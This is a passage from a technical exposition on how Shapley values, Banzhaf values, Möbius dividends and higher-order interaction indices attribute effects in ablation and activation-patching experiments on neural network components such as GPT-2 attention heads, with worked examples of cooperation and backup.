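Aghilar and colleagues describe heads 4.11, 9.9 and 10.0 as nearly invisible when tested alone. That description fits the first two, but head 10.0 has a visible effect alone, in the wrong direction, and raises the logit difference by up to 0.78 in some other backgrounds. Head 9.6 looks mildly helpful alone but can lower the logit difference by 1.21 when other heads are present. The Shapley value, the Banzhaf value and the single-ablation score are differently weighted averages of such changes, so each must lie between the values in the last two columns. For these heads, that range often isn't enough to determine the sign.

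### The multilinear extension connects the four scores

The polynomial f from the previous section, which has the dividends as its coefficients, is the multilinear extension that Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, introduced to help calculate the values of large games. Differentiating it with respect to x_i removes every term without i and deletes x_i from the rest. If all the other variables then equal t, the result is

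g_i(t) = Σ_{S∋i} m(S) t^(|S|−1)

This is the expected effect of restoring component i when each other component is independently intact with probability t. At t = 0, everything else is ablated, and only m({i}) remains (0⁰ counts as 1 here). At t = 1, everything else is intact, which gives the single-ablation score. Owen (1975) showed in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value* that t = 1/2 gives the Banzhaf value.

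The Shapley value is the average of g_i(t) over all t from 0 to 1, because the average of t^(k−1) is 1/k. Random arrival times give the same result. If every component arrives at an independent, uniformly random time between 0 and 1, all orders are equally likely. When component i arrives at time t, each other component is already present with probability t, so averaging over arrival times is the same as averaging over orders.

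For the example, g₁(t) and g₂(t) are both 2 − t − t², and g₃(t) is 2t − t².

| Score | Value of t | Share of a dividend of order k | Component 1 | Component 2 | Component 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring one | 0 | 1 if k = 1, otherwise 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2^(k−1) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 3.25 |
| Ablating one | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley | average over 0 to 1 | 1/k | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.67 | 3 |

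The totals also follow from the curves. If every component is intact with probability t, the expected score is f(t, t, t) = 4t − t³. The three curves add up to its slope, 4 − 3t². The average slope from t = 0 to t = 1 must equal the total rise, v(N) − v(∅) = 3, but the slope at a single point can be higher or lower.

Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979), in *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, proved that many other rules have the same structure. They considered scoring rules that meet four conditions: the scores are linear in the set function v, they don't depend on how the components are labeled, they are never negative if restoring a component can never lower v, and they equal the components' fixed contributions when there are no interactions. Every such rule, for any number of components, averages g_i(t) over some probability distribution of t. The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅) for every set function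 only if the average of t^(k−1) is 1/k for every k. Only the uniform distribution has this property, so the Shapley value is the only rule in the family with this total.

Marichal and Mathonet compare the Shapley and Banzhaf values by treating the probability that a component is intact as unknown. Averaging over a single probability shared by all components gives the Shapley value, while averaging over a separate probability for each component gives the Banzhaf value.

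The curve g_i also helps with computation, because it is a polynomial of degree at most n − 1, so n points determine it. Heidari and Rabusseau (2026), in *TN-SHAP-G*, first approximate the model's set function with one that takes little compute to evaluate. They then calculate Shapley values by evaluating the approximation's curve at a few points and integrating. On the network itself, even one point on the curve is an average over 2^(n−1) backgrounds.

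### Which assumptions lead to equal shares

Dixit and colleagues list the usual axioms for the Shapley value when they apply it to the units of a network. Like the dividends, the values must add up to the full gain (here called efficiency), and a component that never contributes must receive zero. Components that contribute equally to every coalition must receive equal values (symmetry), and a component's value in the sum of two games must equal the sum of its values in each game (additivity).

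Additivity lets us score each term m(S)u_S of the set function separately. Components outside S never contribute to this term, so they receive nothing from it. The members of S are interchangeable, so they receive equal amounts. Efficiency requires these amounts to add up to m(S), so each member receives m(S)/|S|.

Only the symmetry axiom requires equal shares, so dropping it allows many other divisions. The *Harsanyi set* contains every set of scores we can get by dividing each dividend among the members of its group in non-negative shares that add up to one. Dehez traces it to independent work by Valery Vasil'ev and by Peter Hammer, Uri Peled and Sven Sorensen in the 1970s. We get exactly this set by requiring efficiency, additivity, the zero rule and that no component scores below zero when all the dividends are non-negative.

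The set can be wide. In the example, component 1 scores 3 if it receives the whole dividend of {1, 3} and none of the two negative dividends, and −1 if it receives all of both negative dividends and none of the positive one. The second result is hard to defend because restoring component 1 never lowers the network's score. Dehez reports that a stronger condition excludes such results: if restoring a component never lowers the score of any coalition, no component may score below zero. The remaining scores are averages over arrival orders, some of which may be more likely than others. Component 1 can then score anything from 0 to 3.

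Weighted Shapley values, which Shapley also introduced in 1953, are a smaller family. Each component has a positive weight w_i, and its share of a group's dividend is its weight divided by the total weight of the group. The ratio between two components' shares is therefore the same in every group they both belong to.

The weighted shares again follow from random arrival times. If component i arrives by time t with probability t^(w_i), heavier components tend to arrive later, and the probability that i is the last member of S to arrive equals its weighted share. *The multilinear extension and the coalition structure value* (1993) notes that Ehud Kalai and Dov Samet used Owen's integration method for these values.

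A component's weight doesn't measure its importance, because a higher weight can reduce its score. Doubling the weight of component 1 in the example lowers its score from 1.17 to 0.83. Component 1 now arrives after component 2 more often, when the job they can both do is already done. In terms of dividends, it takes a larger share of the −2. According to Dehez, a higher weight is guaranteed never to reduce a component's score only if the game is convex. In a convex game, a component's contribution never shrinks as others join, so networks with backup components aren't convex.

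### When one component feeds another

Suppose head A writes information into the residual stream, and head B in a later layer reads it and raises the score by 1. Neither head has any effect without the other. The set function is the unanimity game of the two heads, so swapping them doesn't change it, and symmetry gives each a value of 0.5. The objection is that A and B have different roles. The architecture shows which comes first, but the set function doesn't include this order.

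Dehez describes a proposal by René van den Brink, Gerard van der Laan and Vasil'ev for using such information. They draw arrows between players to show who precedes whom, and require the earlier player's share of every common dividend to be at least as large as the later player's. Equal shares always satisfy this rule, but so does giving everything to A. Their results apply only to games without negative dividends, so they don't cover networks with backup.

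The order of computation could equally justify giving B the larger share. If we restore the heads in layer order, restoring A changes nothing and restoring B then adds the whole point. If we restore them in reverse, the point comes from adding A. Knowing which component comes first therefore doesn't settle which one should get the larger share.

Equal shares already reflect some forms of dependence. If A feeds two later heads, each of which adds 1, then A belongs to two groups with a dividend of 1 and has a Shapley value of 1, while the later heads have 0.5 each. Dehez gives a longer chain from the law of damages, in which each wrongdoer causes additional harm that could occur only because of those who acted before. With three wrongdoers and one unit of additional harm from each, the groups {1}, {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3} each have a dividend of 1. The Shapley values are 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33, so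 the first wrongdoer pays most of the damages. Three heads would have the same values if each needed all the earlier ones.

It is reasonable to require symmetry when summarising how the output depends on the components, because switching A and B on and off can't distinguish them. But symmetry is a poor guide to where a piece of information entered the network. Finding that out requires experiments that trace the signal from one component to another.

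### Different networks can have the same values

Three example networks each have two components and an intact score of 2. In the first, both components are necessary, like the battery and the bulb. In the second, each component adds 1 independently. In the third, either component produces the full score alone, like the two rock throwers.

| Network | m(1) | m(2) | m(1, 2) | Restoring one | Ablating one | Shapley and Banzhaf |
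|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Independent | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Either suffices | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Each component's Shapley and Banzhaf values are both 1 in all three networks. Yet ablating one component removes the whole score in the first network, half of it in the second and none in the third. The two scores that take little compute do distinguish the networks, because they use opposite backgrounds, while the Shapley and Banzhaf values average over backgrounds.

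Replacing 2^n − 1 dividends with n scores inevitably loses some information. For the ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues studied, ten Shapley values would replace 1,023 dividends. Reporting all four scores for every component retains more information but still doesn't show which other components it interacts with.

In one network of four components, components 1 and 2 add 1 to the score only when both are present, as do components 3 and 4. In a second network, the pairs are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. Every component belongs to one pair with a dividend of 1 in both networks, so g_i(t) = t for all of them. Restoring any one component to a fully ablated network adds 0, ablating any one from the intact network lowers the score by 1, and every Shapley and Banzhaf value is 0.5. But ablating components 1 and 2 together lowers the score by 1 in the first network, where they form a pair, and by 2 in the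 second.

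## How do interaction scores for groups redistribute the same dividends?

To tell those two networks apart, we need a score for each pair. The dividends already provide one, since m({1, 2}) is 1 where components 1 and 2 form a pair and 0 where they don't. But a dividend describes a group's joint effect when every other component is ablated, and that effect can change when others are present. An interaction index is a group score that can also account for the effect when others are present. Like Shapley and Banzhaf values, interaction indices give smaller groups shares of the dividends of larger groups, and the shares depend on the index.

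### One joint effect for every background

As before, the joint effect of a group T on a background S of other intact components is

Δ_T v(S) = Σ_{R⊆S} m(T ∪ R)

In the three-component network, the joint effect of components 1 and 2 is −2 without component 3 and −3 with it. The joint effect of components 1 and 3 is 1 without component 2 and 0 with it, because component 3 then already has component 2 to strengthen. To give a pair a single score, we have to choose one background or average over several.

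The dividend m(T) is the joint effect of T on the empty background. When all other components are intact, the joint effect is Σ_{S⊇T} m(S), the sum of the dividends of every group S that contains T.

The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens proposed in 1999, averages over backgrounds. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, describe it as a random process. Fuse the members of T into one artificial player, add all the players in a random order, and measure the joint effect of T on the background of those that arrived before the fused player. A larger group S contributes its dividend if all its members outside T have already arrived. Together with the fused player, these outsiders make |S| − |T| + 1 players, each equally likely to be the last, so

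I(T) = Σ_{S⊇T} m(S) / (|S| − |T| + 1)

Kępczyński and Skibski (2025), in *Union Shapley Value*, derive the same formula algebraically. For a single component it is the Shapley value.

The Banzhaf interaction index again uses coin flips. Each component outside T is intact with probability one half, and the |S| − |T| outsiders in S are all intact with probability 1/2^(|S|−|T|), so

I_B(T) = Σ_{S⊇T} m(S) / 2^(|S|−|T|)

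Grabisch and Miranda (2018) note in *Exact bounds of the Möbius inverse of monotone set functions* that this is the plain average of the joint effect over all backgrounds. The Shapley version instead gives every *size* of background the same total weight.

The four scores are again related through a probability t. If each component outside T is intact with probability t, the expected joint effect is Σ_{S⊇T} m(S) t^(|S|−|T|). Differentiating the multilinear extension gives the same sum. It equals the dividend at t = 0, the Banzhaf index at t = 1/2, and the effect in the intact network at t = 1. Its average over all t is the Shapley index.

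| Group | Others absent (dividend) | Others present | Shapley interaction | Banzhaf interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −2 | −3 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf columns agree because only one component is outside each pair, and both methods count it as present half the time. The two scores can differ once a group has two or more members outside the pair. Each pair in a group of four receives a third of the group's dividend under the Shapley rule and a quarter under the Banzhaf rule. In a group of ten, the shares are 1/9 and 1/256, so the Banzhaf index gives almost no weight to the dividends of very large groups.

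### Opposite effects can cancel

Suppose a network of three components scores 1 when at least two are intact and 0 otherwise. Two components have a joint effect of +1 when the third is absent, because both are needed, and −1 when it is present, because either is enough. Both indices average these effects to 0 for every pair. Dhamdhere and colleagues use this majority function to argue against the Shapley interaction index, since a function that depends entirely on cooperation appears to have no pairwise interaction. The zero is correct as an average, but a reader who sees only the pair scores can't distinguish this network from one whose components work independently.

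The trio's score of −2 does show the difference, though Dhamdhere and colleagues find that number unintuitive. The three pairs have dividends of 1 each, which add up to 3, and the trio's −2 brings the total back to the actual output of 1. According to Grabisch and Miranda, −2 is the lowest dividend a trio can have if outputs run from 0 to 1 and never fall when a component is added. For a group of ten, the limits are −126 and 126, and the same limits apply to both interaction indices. A large group's interaction score can therefore be many times larger than any measured change in output, even when the score is averaged over backgrounds.

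Interaction indices also don't measure how much a network depends on a group. Kępczyński and Skibski illustrate this with a game structured like the four-component network with the pairs {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The interaction index of {1, 2} is 1, while that of {1, 3} is 0 because these components never work together. Yet ablating 1 and 3 does twice as much damage as ablating 1 and 2, because it breaks up both pairs. To measure this dependence, they propose the Union Shapley value, which gives a group T m(S)/|S| from the dividend of every group S that has at least one member in T. It gives {1, 3} a score of 1 and {1, 2} a score of 0.5.

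### Recovering the dividends from the indices

Although each index mixes several dividends, the full set of indices loses nothing. We can look for numbers b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on that undo the Shapley formula:

m(T) = Σ_{S⊇T} b_{|S|−|T|} I(S)

Replacing each I(S) by its dividends turns the right-hand side into a sum of dividends. A group with d more members than T then has the coefficient

Σ_{k=0}^{d} (d choose k) b_k / (d − k + 1)

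This coefficient must be 1 for d = 0, so that m(T) itself remains, and 0 for every larger d. Multiplying it by d + 1 gives Σ_{k=0}^{d} (d + 1 choose k) b_k, so this sum must be zero for every d ≥ 1, with b₀ = 1. These conditions are the standard definition of the Bernoulli numbers B_k, which begin 1, −1/2, 1/6, 0, −1/30, so b_k = B_k.

In the example, the inverse gives components 1 and 2 a joint dividend of −2.5 − ½ × (−1) = −2. It gives component 1 alone a dividend of 1.17 − ½ × (−2.5 + 0.5) + ⅙ × (−1) = 2.

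The Banzhaf version has a simpler inverse. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, give it as

m(T) = Σ_{S⊇T} (−1/2)^(|S|−|T|) I_B(S)

Banzhaf indices are also Fourier coefficients up to a factor that depends only on the size of the group.

Recovering the dividend of T requires the indices of every group that contains T, up to the full set N. With all 144 heads of GPT-2 small as players, there are too many of these indices to compute.

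### Scores up to a maximum order

Experimenters therefore usually choose a maximum order k and score only groups of up to k components. With k = 2, the 144 heads have 144 single scores and 10,296 pair scores. Ideally, these scores together would add up to v(N) − v(∅), as Shapley values do.

Shapley interaction indices don't add up to the total, which is 3 in the example. The single scores are Shapley values, which already add up to 3, and the pair scores add another −1.5. Keeping only the dividends up to order 2 gives 4 instead, because it leaves out the trio's dividend of −1. Each method for limited orders is a rule for distributing that −1 among the smaller groups.

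This is how Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe the whole field. If a method is linear in the set function, then knowing what it does with the dividend of each group determines all its scores. Each further condition restricts the rule:

- Completeness requires the shares of a dividend to add up to one.
- The null-feature condition allows a group's dividend to go only to the group itself or its subgroups.
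- Symmetry gives subgroups of the same size equal shares.
- The baseline test, in its version for limited orders, lets every group of up to k components keep its own dividend and pass none of it to its subgroups.

For k = 2, these conditions leave one free choice for each group size above two, namely how much of the dividend each pair receives. The remainder, which can be negative, is divided equally among the single members.

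**Shapley–Taylor.** Dhamdhere and colleagues leave every score below order k equal to its dividend and send all larger dividends to groups of exactly k components:

ST_k(T) = m(T) if |T| < k, and Σ_{S⊇T} m(S) / (|S| choose k) if |T| = k

One way to share out the dividend of S is to let components arrive in a random order and give the dividend to the last k members of S to arrive. With k = 1, this gives the Shapley value. With k = 2, each pair in the example receives a third of the trio's −1, so {1, 2} scores −2.33, and {1, 3} and {2, 3} score 0.67 each. The single scores stay at 2, 2 and 0, and the total is 3. Scores for groups smaller than k are easy to interpret, but the score for a group of size k mixes its own dividend with shares of the dividends of many larger groups.

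**n-Shapley values.** Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, in effect apply the Bernoulli inverse and leave out all indices above order k (the n in the name is this maximum order):

Φ_k(T) = Σ_{S⊇T, |S|≤k} B_{|S|−|T|} I(S)

In terms of dividends, T keeps m(T) and receives a share of every group S ⊃ T with more than k members. The share is

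Σ_{j=0}^{k−|T|} (|S|−|T| choose j) B_j / (|S| − |T| − j + 1)

With k = 2, each pair's score is its Shapley interaction index, and each component's score is its Shapley value minus half the indices of its pairs. In the example, the single components score 2.17, 2.17 and 0.17, while their dividends are 2, 2 and 0. Each of the three pairs' scores includes half of the trio's dividend of −1, which totals −1.5, so each component's score includes +1/6 to bring the total back to −1. When k equals the number of components, every group has its own score, and the scores equal the dividends.

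**Faith-Shap.** Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, start from prediction instead. They look for scores on groups of up to k components such that adding the scores of all the groups inside a subset comes as close as possible to that subset's measured score. "Close" means a weighted squared error, with the same weights that produce Shapley values when k = 1 and an exact match for the empty and intact networks. The solution is

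F_k(T) = m(T) + (−1)^(k−|T|) × |T|/(k+|T|) × (k choose |T|) × Σ_{S⊃T, |S|>k} c(S) m(S)

where c(S) = (|S|−1 choose k) / (|S|+k−1 choose k+|T|). For a trio's dividend and k = 2, the shares are the same as for n-Shapley values, so the scores in the example are too. The two methods differ for groups of four or more. Weighting all subsets equally gives Faith-Banzhaf, in which the share of m(S) is (−1)^(k−|T|) (|S|−|T|−1 choose k−|T|) / 2^(|S|−|T|). Its scores don't have to match the intact network exactly, as was the case with Banzhaf values.

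**Recursive Shapley.** Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe another rule, which applies the Shapley value to its own output. To split the dividend of a group S, it in effect draws a member of S at random k times, with replacement, and gives each set of members a share equal to the chance of drawing exactly that set. With k = 2, the battery and the bulb of the torch each get a quarter of their joint dividend and the pair gets only half, although neither part does anything alone. This breaks the baseline test, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also give an augmented version that uses the draws only for groups larger than k.

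For k = 2, the following shares apply to the dividend of a group with s members, where s is at least 3.

| Rule | Each pair | Each member | Pair and member, s = 3 | Pair and member, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Taylor | 2/(s(s−1)) | 0 | 0.33 and 0 | 0.02 and 0 |
| Augmented recursive Shapley | 2/s² | 1/s² | 0.22 and 0.11 | 0.02 and 0.01 |
| n-Shapley | 1/(s−1) | 1/s − 1/2 | 0.50 and −0.17 | 0.11 and −0.40 |
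| Faith-Shap | 6/(s(s+1)) | −2(s−2)/(s(s+1)) | 0.50 and −0.17 | 0.05 and −0.15 |

Under all four rules, a component's single score plus half of each pair score that includes it equals its ordinary Shapley value. The Shapley values therefore give no reason to prefer one rule over another.

### What the cut-off loses

A torch that also needs a switch has only one nonzero dividend, which is 1 for the trio of parts. At order 2, Shapley–Taylor gives each of the three pairs a score of 0.33, although no pair produces light. Faith-Shap and n-Shapley give each pair 0.5 and each single part −0.17, although adding a part never reduces the light.

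A different device with exactly these numbers as its dividends, and a dividend of zero at order 3, would have the same order-2 scores. Bordt and von Luxburg make the general point that different functions can have the same n-Shapley values as long as the maximum order is below the number of players. A positive pair score may therefore come from the pair itself or from larger groups that contain it, and a negative score for a single component doesn't necessarily mean that the component does harm.

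How much the redistribution matters depends on the sizes of the dividends above order k. If they are all zero, n-Shapley, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap scores all equal the dividends, as Bordt and von Luxburg prove for models with interactions of limited order. So if two of these methods give different scores for the same network, the network must have non-zero dividends above order k. The scores can also agree when those dividends are non-zero, because the shares of several large groups can cancel.

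The methods also produce different errors when their scores are used to rebuild the set function. For the three-component network, the order-2 Shapley–Taylor scores give the correct values for the empty network, the single components and the intact network, but the value for every pair is 0.33 too low. Faith-Shap matches only the empty and intact networks exactly and is off by 0.17 on each of the other six subsets, but its total squared error is half that of Shapley–Taylor.

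### The disagreement over which rule to use

For single components, only the Shapley value satisfies the four usual axioms. The natural extensions of these axioms to groups don't determine a unique index, so researchers who want one have to add another requirement.

Grabisch and Roubens dropped efficiency and used a recursive axiom, which requires a pair's score to equal the change in one member's value when the other goes from always absent to always present. In the example, component 1 has a Shapley value of 2.5 when component 2 is always absent and 0 when it is always present, so the pair scores −2.5. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider efficiency more important and argue that interaction scores become inflated without it. In their example, three features contribute 1 each, plus a bonus of c when all three are present. The Shapley interaction indices of the three pairs add up to 1.5c, while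 the Shapley–Taylor scores add up to c. Subtracting the excess from the single scores, as n-Shapley does, leaves 1 − c/6 for each feature (the paper prints 1 − c/3, but then the total would be wrong). If the bonus is above 6, every feature has a negative score even though each always helps.

Efficiency alone doesn't single out Shapley–Taylor. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that Shapley–Taylor scores add up correctly for each arrival order separately, so they still add up if some orders are more likely than others. To get a unique index, Dhamdhere and colleagues also need symmetry and an "interaction distribution" axiom. This axiom forbids giving any part of a larger group's dividend to subgroups below order k, which comes close to assuming the rule it is meant to justify.

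Tsai and colleagues object that the recursive and interaction distribution axioms are less natural than Shapley's own. They prove that Faith-Shap is the only best-fit index that satisfies the four extended axioms. Their main example is a task for 11 people. Nobody can do it alone, so a single person earns 0. A larger team of s people earns s minus 0.1 for every pair in it, because two people sometimes fail to cooperate. Tsai and colleagues think the scores should be about 1 for each person and −0.1 for each pair.

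The joint effect of two people in this game is 1.9 with nobody else present, −1.1 with one other person, and −0.1 with two or more. The indices weight these situations differently, so they disagree even about the sign of the joint effect.

| Pair score (k = 2 where it applies) | Weight on no others | Weight on one other | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 100% | 0% | 1.9 |
| Shapley–Taylor | 18% | 16% | 0.1 |
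| Shapley interaction | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Faith-Shap | 5% | 8% | −0.09 |
| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | 2% | −0.11 |
| All others present | 0% | 0% | −0.1 |

If the loss per pair rises to 0.2, the full team earns nothing. All the Shapley–Taylor scores are then 0, although every team of two to ten people still earns something. This is a serious weakness for anyone who wants to know how ordinary-sized teams perform. With a loss of 0.1, a team of five earns 4, while Shapley–Taylor scores predict 1 and Faith-Shap predicts about 3.8. But Faith-Shap also predicts that one person would earn 0.95, although nobody can do the task alone. Shapley–Taylor correctly gives a single person a score of 0. The best fit depends on which subsets someone wants to predict well.

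Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, propose a directional score that measures how much the presence of player j changes the score that some method gives to player i. When that method is the Shapley value, j's influence on i and i's influence on j add up to their Shapley–Taylor score of order 2, and the two are always equal because the set function contains no information about direction. They can differ only if the underlying method also uses information from inside the model, such as gradients.

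Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that a single best method exists, because different combinations of reasonable axioms conflict and each leads to its own unique index. They think the choice should depend on the goal, and suggest methods like Shapley–Taylor for finding strong interactions of exactly size k, and recursive methods for emphasising interactions of all sizes up to k. This seems the better position for ablation experiments, where goals differ. Someone who wants to know what two attention heads can do by themselves needs their dividend. Someone who wants to predict the results of untried ablations needs a best fit, weighted towards the kind of ablation in question. To find out whether one head backs up another in the working model, they need the joint effect with all other components intact, which takes only four runs to measure.

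## Does it matter whether one starts from the ablated or the intact network?

The joint effect of two heads in an otherwise intact network is also a dividend, up to sign, but of the damage game w instead of the presence game v. The damage game is also a set function, so it has exactly one set of dividends, m_w. Both sets of dividends come from the same 2^n runs and each determines the other, but the dividend of a given pair of components can be positive in one set and negative in the other.

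### Deriving the damage dividends

The damage game is w(A) = v(N) − v(N∖A), and its Möbius transform is

m_w(T) = Σ_{A⊆T} (−1)^{|T|−|A|} [v(N) − v(N∖A)]

If T is not empty, half of its subsets have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so the constant v(N) cancels. In the remaining runs, every component outside T is intact and only the members of T vary. Let W = T∖A be the members of T that stay intact. Then N∖A = (N∖T) ∪ W and |T| − |A| = |W|, so

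m_w(T) = −Σ_{W⊆T} (−1)^{|W|} v((N∖T) ∪ W)

The discrete derivative Δ_T v(N∖T), which is the joint effect of T when everything else is intact, has the same terms with the signs (−1)^{|T|−|W|}. The two sets of signs differ by a factor of (−1)^{|T|}, so m_w(T) = (−1)^{|T|+1} Δ_T v(N∖T). This derivative is the sum of the dividends of all groups that contain T, which gives

m_w(T) = (−1)^{|T|+1} Σ_{S⊇T} m(S)

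Exchanging m and m_w gives the formula for the way back, because the damage game of w is v again, minus the constant v(∅).

The formula appears under several names. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, 2000) calls w the dual of v and the sum over larger groups the co-Möbius transform. *Bi-capacities Part II* (Grabisch and Labreuche, 2007) calls w the conjugate and states the relation with the same alternating sign. It shows that the Shapley interaction index changes only by this sign, since the index averages over all backgrounds.

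### Two descriptions of one network

In *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal (2006) call the dividend m(T) the "internal" interaction index because it measures the interaction among the players in T when no other players are present. They call the co-Möbius transform the "external" index because it measures that interaction when all the other players are present.

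Grabisch and colleagues use Taylor expansions of the multilinear extension f, the polynomial whose coefficients are the dividends. Expanding f around the fully ablated network, where every x_i is 0, gives the dividends, while expanding it around the intact network, where every x_i is 1, gives the joint effects in the intact network. The second expansion also explains the sign in the duality formula. Its terms contain products of factors (x_i − 1), and each factor is −1 when component i is ablated, so the term for a group T has |T| minus signs, and counting damage as a loss adds one more.

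For the three-component network, a substitution gives the damage dividends directly. Let y_i = 1 − x_i, so that y_i is 1 when component i is ablated. The polynomial (2 + x₃)(x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) becomes (3 − y₃)(1 − y₁y₂), and subtracting it from the intact score of 3 gives

w = y₃ + 3y₁y₂ − y₁y₂y₃

| Group | Presence dividend m | Joint effect, others intact | Damage dividend m_w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
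| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2 | −2 | −3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The damage dividends describe what happens as the intact network loses components. If it loses all three, the dividends of 1 for component 3 and 3 for the pair {1, 2} add up to 4, one more than the network had, because both count component 3's extra point. The trio's dividend of −1 corrects for this double counting.

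The pair {1, 2} has a dividend of −2 in the presence game and 3 in the damage game. The sizes differ because the overlap between components 1 and 2 grows from 2 to 3 when component 3 is present. The signs differ only because the first game measures what components add and the second measures the damage from removing them. Having both components adds less than the sum of their separate contributions, while removing both does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone.

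The pair {1, 3} has a dividend of 1 in the presence game but 0 in the damage game, so an experimenter who tests only the intact network and versions with a few components ablated would find no interaction between components 1 and 3.

If all the dividends are known, the choice of game doesn't matter, because the duality formula converts the dividends of one game into those of the other. But in large networks, experimenters can usually measure only low-order dividends. With the 144 heads of GPT-2 small as players, finding all dividends up to order 2 takes 10,441 runs in either game. The presence game uses runs with at most two heads intact, and the damage game uses runs with at most two heads ablated. These sets of runs don't overlap, so the low-order dividends of one game don't constrain those of the other.

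### When the network requires every component, or any one is enough

Suppose a network of n components scores 1 if all of them are intact and 0 otherwise. Its set function is the unanimity game of N, so the presence game has a single non-zero dividend, m(N) = 1. In the damage game, ablating any non-empty group lowers the score by 1. The duality formula gives every non-empty group T a dividend of (−1)^{|T|+1}, so there are 2^n − 1 non-zero dividends.

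If any one component is enough for the full score, the counts are reversed. Only ablating all n components does damage, so the damage game has one non-zero dividend and the presence game has 2^n − 1, which is 1,023 for ten components.

The next table shows the dividends for three components. All groups of the same order have the same dividend.

| Order | All three required: m | All three required: m_w | Any one enough: m | Any one enough: m_w |
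|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Work on the inputs of neural networks uses the same symmetry. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) calls the ordinary dividend of a group S of input variables an AND interaction. It defines an OR interaction as −Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(N∖T), which is the damage dividend of S. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) repeats the proof that swapping the masked and unmasked states of the inputs turns each kind of interaction into the other.

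Using AND and OR terms together can shorten the description further. Suppose a network of ten components scores one point if the first five are all intact and another point if any of the last five is intact. There are 32 non-zero dividends whether one starts from the ablated or the intact network, but one AND term and one OR term describe the network completely. This mixed list isn't unique, though, because either kind of term can reproduce the scores by itself, apart from a constant, and many mixtures of the two also fit.

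Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for similar patterns among the connections of GPT-2 small. They sorted the connections into AND gates, OR gates and "ADDER" gates, in which each connection contributes separately. They then removed one or two connections leading into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. For AND gates, removing two had about the same effect as removing one, so the pair's damage dividend is negative. For ADDER gates, removing two had a much larger effect than removing one. Removing one connection of an OR gate had little effect, but this is weaker evidence, since Chen and colleagues had classified connections as OR partly because corrupting one alone seemed not to matter.

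### Synergy and redundancy

Researchers often call a positive interaction synergy and a negative one redundancy. Fujimoto and colleagues read the sign of a pair's interaction this way, calling the positive case "complementary". This reading fits the presence game but has to be reversed in the damage game, because two components that back each other up have a positive pair dividend there.

For example, the usual reading would be wrong for the interactions Gong and colleagues use to study backup heads. They apply the Möbius transform to the changes that ablations cause in the logits, with the intact network as the reference, so their interactions are damage dividends. A backup that does nothing in the intact network has a damage dividend of zero on its own, and so does a component that never matters. They prove that scores based only on a component's activation, derivative and single-ablation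 effect in the intact network can fail to distinguish the two.

Removing the main components first can change the effect of ablating a candidate component. Gong and colleagues show that this change is the sum of the damage dividends of all groups made up of the candidate and at least one removed component. In the three-component network, ablating component 1 causes no damage while component 2 is intact, but 3 points of damage once component 2 is gone. The increase of 3 is the damage dividend of the pair.

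Changing the sign convention doesn't always let us tell from a dividend whether components cooperate or back each other up. A trio's dividend can be positive in either case, as with the three rock throwers, and it is 1 in all four columns of the table above.

Even for a pair, the same dividend can correctly describe opposite relations. In the earlier example, the network scores 1 when at least two of its three components are intact. Ablating at least two of them lowers the score from 1 to 0, so v and w are the same function and have the same dividends: 0 for each component, 1 for each pair and −2 for the trio. In the presence game, a pair's dividend of 1 reflects cooperation, because the two components score 1 together but 0 alone. In the damage game, it reflects backup, because the score stays at 1 when either component is ablated alone and falls to 0 only when both are.

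### Activation patching as a game with two players

Activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of a model into another, also has two versions with different starting points. Both use a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. Denoising copies a clean output into the corrupted run and measures how much of the behaviour returns. Noising copies a corrupted output into the clean run and measures how much of the behaviour is lost. Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether a component's output is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and noising as a test of whether the output is necessary to maintain it.

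Vaidvanathan and colleagues explain the difference between the two results by looking at the paths around the component M. If M is an attention head, its bypass B consists of the other heads in its layer and the residual stream that runs past it. If M is an MLP block, B is the residual stream alone. Later layers receive the sum of the outputs of M and B.

We can treat M and B as two players, each of which counts as present when it has its value from the clean prompt. Four runs give all the values of this presence game. v({M, B}) is the score of the clean run and v(∅) that of the corrupted run, while v({M}) and v({B}) are the scores with only M or only B clean. The two patching effects are then

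denoising: v({M}) − v(∅) = m({M})

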